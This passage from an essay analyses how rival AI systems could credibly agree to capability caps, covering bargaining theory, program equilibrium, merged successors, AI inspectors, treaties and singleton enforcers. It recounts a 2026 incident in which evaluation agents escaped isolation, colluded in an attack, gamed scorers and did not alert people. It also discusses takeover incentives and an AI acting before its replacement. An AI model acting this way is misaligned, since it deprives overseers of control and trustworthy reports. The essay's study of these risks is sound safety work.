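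| What A takes next year | What B gets | Highest $p$ that keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| The least it would accept | $110 - 100p$ | 70% |
| Half of what they save by not fighting, plus its value for a fight | $100 - 100p$ | 60% |
| As much as it can without provoking a fight | $90 - 100p$ | 50% |

In the middle row, A would get 60 by accepting a limit at 60%, but only 40 if its growth provoked B to attack. So a growing system can have a selfish reason to hold itself back. Fearon noticed the same incentive among states, and thought it might explain the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

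*War as a Commitment Problem* traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. Recursive self-improvement could shift power much further and faster than any state has, so AI systems might have an unusually strong incentive to agree on a limit.

But the argument supports only a limit on how fast one system grows relative to another. If A and B improve at the same speed, each still has an even chance of winning next year and neither has a reason to attack. They could grow together indefinitely, far past the point where people could oversee either of them. In Fearon's model, they have no reason to adopt the kind of cap people would want unless people are also a party to the bargain.

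### When a limit on growth is not enough

A first-strike advantage can prevent peace even when neither system is growing. Suppose two systems are dividing something worth 100, fighting costs each of them 10, and whichever attacks first wins everything 70% of the time. Each then expects 60 from attacking, and no division gives both that much. Stable deals disappear once the attacker's chance of winning exceeds 60%. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot first. If cyberattacks give AI systems a similar advantage, better defences would help more than a limit on growth.

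The systems might also disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each expects 90 from a fight and a deal is impossible. Revealing what they can do might settle the disagreement, but it could also remove their advantage. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan had much better intelligence and a plan of attack based on it. Fearon points out that explaining the plan to the Russians could have ruined it. Similarly, an AI that has found a flaw in a rival's security can't prove that it knows the flaw without giving the rival a chance to fix it.

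Fearon also assumes that the sides can divide what they are competing for. An AI whose goal needs nearly all the available computing power might get almost nothing from half of it. The two systems could still draw lots or take turns, but the loser of the draw would have to keep its word, which brings back the commitment problem.

### Programs that can read each other

AI systems may have an advantage over states in making promises because they could show each other their code. Suppose two systems face the same kind of choice as two competing developers. Each gets 2 if both keep a limit and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that system gets 3 and the other gets 0. Ordinarily both would break it and get 1 each.

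Each side could instead choose a program that reads the other's program before deciding whether to keep the limit. One such program keeps the limit if the other program is identical to itself and breaks it otherwise. If both sides choose this program, both get 2, and a side that switches to a program that breaks the limit gets only 1. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called such a stable pair of programs a program equilibrium. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) notes that two economists had described the same trick in the 1980s.

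Cooperation that depends on two programs having identical code is fragile. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy of the program makes the other copy defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. This approach would therefore fail between systems from two companies, which would never have identical code.

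A more flexible program could simulate the other program to see what it does. But if the other program does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever decides.

Barasz and colleagues replaced simulation with proof. Their program, FairBot, keeps the limit if it can prove that the other program will keep the limit when facing it. Two FairBots will both keep the limit, even though each proof seems to depend on the other and so both should fail. Critch writes that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try this puzzle without hints, and all of them got it wrong at first.

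In fact, both keep the limit. Let $P$ be the statement that the first program keeps it and $Q$ the statement that the second does, and write $\Box$ for "there is a proof that". By design,

$$\Box P \rightarrow Q \quad\text{and}\quad \Box Q \rightarrow P$$

A proof that both keep the limit would include a proof for each, so together these give

$$\Box(P \wedge Q) \rightarrow (P \wedge Q)$$

According to Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove a statement of this form can also prove $P \wedge Q$. Both programs therefore find the proof they are looking for and keep the limit. The theorem helps here, although it also makes it hard for an AI to approve a smarter successor by proof.

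FairBot never keeps the limit when the other program breaks it, as long as FairBot's proof system proves only true statements. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the same argument, under the same assumption, for policies that take one another's code as input. Two FairBots can also cooperate if they are written in different programming languages, and even if they use somewhat different proof systems.

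Real programs can't search through proofs forever. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that programs of this general kind still cooperate if they can search far enough. The programs don't need to be alike, but each has to cooperate whenever it finds a suitable proof that the other will.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that keeps the limit no matter what, which Barasz and colleagues saw as a weakness. They designed another program, PrudentBot, that cooperates with FairBot and with itself but breaks the limit against an unconditional cooperator, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2. If developers trained a system to stay under a cap whatever its rivals did, a rival that worked like PrudentBot would take advantage of it, so somebody else would have to enforce the cap on the rival.

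### Cooperation by simulation

Caspar Oesterheld, in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), found a way to use simulation without the endless loop. His program has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of keeping the limit without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies the result. If both sides use this program with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the chain of simulations stops after about 20 steps on average. The last simulated program keeps the limit, and each earlier one copies it.

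Suppose a different program keeps the limit with probability $q$ when it plays against Oesterheld's. With the payoffs above, it can expect

$$1 + 2\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,q$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a program that always keeps the limit gets 2 and one that always breaks it gets 1.1. Cheating a little doesn't help either, because the total rises steadily with $q$.

An AI could run many tests on a copy of its rival and then treat the rival as the copy treated it, which is easier to imagine in practice than a search for proofs. This approach assumes that the copy behaves the same in a simulation as the original does in reality, an assumption that gets less realistic as models get better at recognising tests. A rival that can recognise simulations could keep to the limit in every test and break it in reality.

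### A successor with merged goals

Two AI systems could also avoid having to trust each other by building a successor that pursues both their goals, then handing their resources over to it. Each would watch the construction, and neither would have to keep a promise afterwards, because the successor would be in charge.

The way they combine the goals matters. Suppose one system values paperclips and the other values staples, and each unit of resources makes one of either. If the successor maximises a weighted sum with a weight of 0.51 on paperclips and 0.49 on staples, it makes nothing but paperclips, because each unit of resources adds slightly more that way. The staple system would refuse. The systems could instead agree on a product. If $x$ of the 100 units go to paperclips, the successor maximises

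$$x^{w}(100-x)^{1-w}$$

which is highest at $x = 100w$. With $w = 0.51$, paperclips get 51 units and staples get 49. The systems could set $w$ to match whatever each would accept instead of fighting.

To build such a successor, the two systems would need to be able to give an AI exactly the goal they intend, the ability Salib expects to arrive last. Each would also have to be sure that the other hadn't kept a copy of itself or hidden any chips.

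A merger could also break the cap. If two systems are each just under the limit, a successor with all their chips and knowledge could easily exceed it. The merger might prevent conflict between the AIs but leave people worse off, facing one stronger system whose goals did not take them into account.

### Showing that the code is the code that runs

In the theory of program equilibrium, each program reads the code that the other side will run. In practice, a system could show its rival one program and run another, and all these methods depend on ruling that out.

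| Method | What the systems must be able to do | How it could fail apart from false code |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Read and compare code | A harmless difference ends cooperation |
| Proof | Prove what the other program will do | The proof is too long to find |
| Simulation | Run the other program in realistic conditions | The program recognises the simulation |
| Merged successor | Build it together and hand over their resources | One side keeps something back, or the successor learns the wrong goal |

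A chip that signs a record of the program it runs would help, because inspectors could confirm that a given program ran on that chip. But they could not tell from the record whether the owner was running a different program on other chips. To rule that out, they would need a nearly complete list of the world's advanced chips, which they would also need to enforce an ordinary compute limit.

Reading the right code may not be enough either. The programs in these papers are a few lines long, but a large model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters, and nobody can currently prove much about what such a model will do. It may be more practical to leave the models out of the proof. Two systems could agree to put their chips under the control of a short program that blocks any training run above the limit unless both sign for it. If the program were a thousand lines long, each system could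 check it even without being able to understand the other system. People could check the program too, and could require their signature as well.

### Rival AIs as checks on one another

People might be able to use the rivalry between AI systems to help enforce the cap. A superintelligence from one developer could inspect another's code, watch for secret training runs and report any breach of the cap. It could notice things people would miss, and it might gain if its rival had to shut down.

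Bribing several such inspectors could get expensive. Suppose breaking the cap is worth 100 to a system, and people pay each of the five rivals watching it 25 for reporting a real breach. The system would have to offer more than 125 to keep them all quiet, so breaking the cap isn't worthwhile. If breaking the cap is worth 1,000, the system can easily offer each rival 100. But it would probably have to pay from what it gains afterwards, when it would be much stronger than the rivals and have little reason to pay. The rivals therefore face the same commitment problem as B, and here it protects people.

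The methods that let AIs make believable promises would remove this protection. If two systems can prove to each other that they will stay under a cap, they can probably also prove that they will share the gains from breaking it. The mathematics of program equilibrium doesn't require cooperation to benefit anyone outside the game. Companies that fix prices, for example, cooperate at their customers' expense. This is a strong reason for people to control the channel through which AIs verify each other's promises, and to allow only promises that people can read.

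The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a worse version of the problem. If only a superintelligence can stop another one, people need several of them, and those could coordinate to take over. He finds the premise worryingly plausible but not certain. Ordinary barriers such as locked-down chips might still stop some systems without help from another superintelligence.

### Evidence from the Hugging Face incident

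The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of how large numbers of capable agents behave when they find each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found during six days at OpenAI.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another during a cybersecurity evaluation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within about five days. Around 700 took part in the attack. Many had a task that was impossible to complete as intended and were looking for a way to fool the program they thought would score them.

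The agents cooperated without much bargaining. METR saw only a few explicit trades and didn't notice agents leaving the work to others. Some agents took on assigning work, and others ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that the group could learn something. In several cases the agent taking the risk already believed its own attempt was ruined, so it may have sacrificed less than it appears.

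The agents also began to develop ways of trusting each other. Without being asked, at least 19 of them posted cryptographic keys that let others check who had written a message, and they sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Checking who wrote a message is also far from proving what another program will do.

The agents did badly as checks on each other. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR's search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, and none of those did. One wrote that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others raised their concerns with the group of agents instead of a person.

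Agents did sometimes refuse to take part or hold one another back, even while the larger attack continued. One agent declined to join the attack. Another wanted to email a real researcher to ask for access to data, but it asked the group first and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning tricking a person into giving access.

All of these agents belonged to OpenAI, many ran on the same or closely related models, and they had similar goals in the evaluation. The incident shows that copies can collude, which is strong evidence against using copies of a model to police each other but much weaker evidence about systems from rival companies. A reader commenting on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, suggests that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating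 and hiding information helped. If so, agents with opposing tasks might have reported each other. If the agents had instead picked up a more general tendency to help other AIs, giving them opposing tasks would help less. Some of them did write about helping their "peers" when they gained nothing from it, so both explanations may be partly right.

The investigation itself relied on AI to check AI. Three investigators had six days and more than a thousand very long transcripts, far too many to read, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to search them. METR acknowledges that the investigators would have had trouble telling if the model had misled them in its analysis.

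A developer that wants to use AIs as checks could at least avoid the conditions of July. The inspectors could come from a different company, have no private channel to the systems they inspect, and be rewarded for each real breach they report. People could plant breaches to see how many the inspectors catch. Failing this test would be a serious warning, but passing it wouldn't show how the inspectors would behave if a real system offered them a share of the world.

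### Deals that include people

In Fearon's terms, people are the declining side in a race with AI. Suppose people would have a 90% chance of winning a conflict with a group of AI systems today but only a 50% chance next year, with the same stakes and costs as before. They can expect 80 from shutting the systems down now, but at most 60 from a deal next year. So even if nobody wants a conflict, people have a reason to act early, and AI systems that want to keep running have a reason to accept a cap that limits the shift in power.

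An AI whose developer is about to replace it is also a declining side, so it may have a reason to act now. A believable promise to that AI might remove this reason, but a cap on future systems wouldn't.

Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), propose making such promises through law. They argue that people and AIs with conflicting goals face something like the game above, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. They would give AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue over injuries. Each side could then gain from a long series of small trades, and would lose those gains by attacking.

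For instance, suppose an AI gains 5 a year from trade and gives each year 95% of the weight of the year before. Peaceful trade is worth

$$\frac{5}{1-0.95} = 100$$

to it. If a successful takeover is worth 1,000 and a failed one is worth nothing, the AI prefers trade as long as its chance of success is below 10%. Rights raise the value of peace, and a cap helps to keep the chance of a takeover low, so the two ideas support each other.

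Promising an AI property rights can conflict with limiting its power. An AI that may own property can save and invest, and after some years of good trading it might own much of the economy. A cap on capability wouldn't prevent that. Legislators could limit how much an AI may own, but each new limit makes the original promise less valuable to the AI and may make it doubt the other promises. A contract is also worth little to an AI that its developer can delete before the payment is due.

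Carlsmith treats such deals as one case of what he calls rewarding cooperation, which means improving what an AI can get without a takeover. He raises several difficulties:

- If a takeover is easy, the AI can get the reward and more by force, so people still need other safeguards.
- People may not know what the AI wants. They could offer things that are useful for almost any goal, such as computing power, or promise to pay later when they have better tools for finding out.
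- The reward has to depend on cooperation, or it may leave the AI just as interested in a takeover.
- The AI has to believe that people will pay.
- The reward has to be large enough to matter to the AI and small enough that people are willing to pay it.

He is most hopeful about things an AI wants soon, because a takeover might come too late to provide them. People can also show more easily that they keep short-term promises than that they will keep one due in fifty years. A capable AI should be good at judging whether a promise is honest, which helps a little, but only if the promise is honest. A company that breaks one such promise could make every later deal harder.

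*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) suggests that governments could strengthen treaties by using AI agents designed to refuse any instruction that breaks them. If a treaty capped the capability of new models, a government's own agents would refuse to help train one above the cap. The government would then have to do the work without them, which could be a large disadvantage if AI does most of the research.

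The other governments would need to know that the agents in use are the ones that follow the treaty, which is the problem of code that behaves differently from how it reads. Someone also has to interpret the treaty. If it bans "substantially more capable" models, agents in Washington and Beijing might each accept their own government's reading. States could send hard cases to a shared panel or ask agents from both sides to agree. Still, a treaty-following agent seems a more realistic goal than a superintelligence that can prove its good intentions. The agent has to recognise and refuse certain kinds of work, and people can test this with cases whose answers they already know.

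### A single enforcer

Rival systems may collude or fight, so some people have proposed a single system strong enough to enforce the limit on everyone else. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called his version an "AI Nanny" in 2012. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to surveillance systems around the world, and would stop anyone from building dangerous technology. Its goals would keep it from quickly increasing its own intelligence and require it to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

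The AI Nanny would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. A world government could also be a singleton.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI would make it possible for such an institution to preserve its goals, and keep acting on them, for millions of years and plausibly trillions. The paper assumes that somebody has learned to align AI systems reliably and that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set the institution up. It does not claim that this outcome is likely.

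The institution would store its goals digitally, with error correction and copies in many places, so that no accident could erase them. Because AI systems' goals can drift as they learn, it could start a copy of an AI in its original state whenever a hard decision came up, which would have had no earlier chance to drift. It could also ask many systems with slightly different experience and follow the majority. If each of 11 systems has a 10% chance of having drifted, independently of the others, the chance that most of them have drifted is about 0.03%. The vote would not correct drift that affects all of them in the same way.

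This may answer the worry that a limit would weaken over many generations of successors, because the original goals remain available for comparison. Finnveden and colleagues list a ban on certain weapons among the goals that an institution could preserve this way, and a cap on AI could presumably be another.

The same stability makes a mistake very hard to correct. If the founders set the cap too low, people might go without cures for diseases for as long as the institution lasted. If they defined capability badly, the institution might enforce that definition for a million years. Finnveden and colleagues warn that a stable institution with poorly chosen and inflexible values could be an existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival or to most of its future. They also note that some stability may be needed to preserve good institutions, such as liberal democracy.

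### Does the enforcer have to exceed the cap?

An AI enforcer may need more capability than the cap allows to defeat superintelligent systems that violate the cap, depending on when the enforcer acts and what counts toward the cap.

An enforcer that acts early has to deal only with systems still at or below the cap, so it could rely on numbers and access. Finnveden and colleagues base their argument on AI of roughly human level, and don't think superintelligence is important to it. An institution with uncontested economic dominance could make loyal AI systems that far outnumber everyone else's, and watch other people closely enough to stop them from building a rival. To enforce a cap, it would mostly have to find large groups of chips, and for that the number of inspectors matters more than their brilliance.

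However, a human-level enforcer might struggle if the cap is far above human level, because the systems it polices could be much more capable than it is. The simplest fix is to let the enforcer's systems be as capable as the cap allows. Each would stay within the cap, but together they would be far more capable than any system they police. A cap should probably count a group of copies as one system, in which case it would need an exception for the enforcer.

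The enforcer's advantage in numbers also gives it only a limited time to find a system that has already broken the cap. Suppose its numbers make it as strong as a single system eight times as capable as the cap allows, and a hidden rival starts at the cap and doubles its capability every two months. The enforcer has

$$2 \times \log_2 8 = 6$$

months before the rival catches up. Doubling the enforcer's advantage adds only two months, so better inspection would soon be worth more than a stronger enforcer.

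If people decide that the enforcer must exceed the cap, they lose much of what the cap was for. They wanted a limit because they couldn't reliably oversee a system above it, and now they would have to trust one that also controls everyone else. They might reduce the danger by making the enforcer very good at a few things, such as recognising chips and reading code, and poor at others, such as persuasion. But it would still have enormous power, because it would need authority to enter data centres and stop work all over the world.

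A deadline like Goertzel's would help only if the enforcer gave up control when the deadline arrived, since by then nobody else might be able to force it to. People could instead divide enforcement among several systems that have separate access and must agree before using force. It would then be harder for one faulty system to take over, but the systems might collude, and people would again need a way to detect this.
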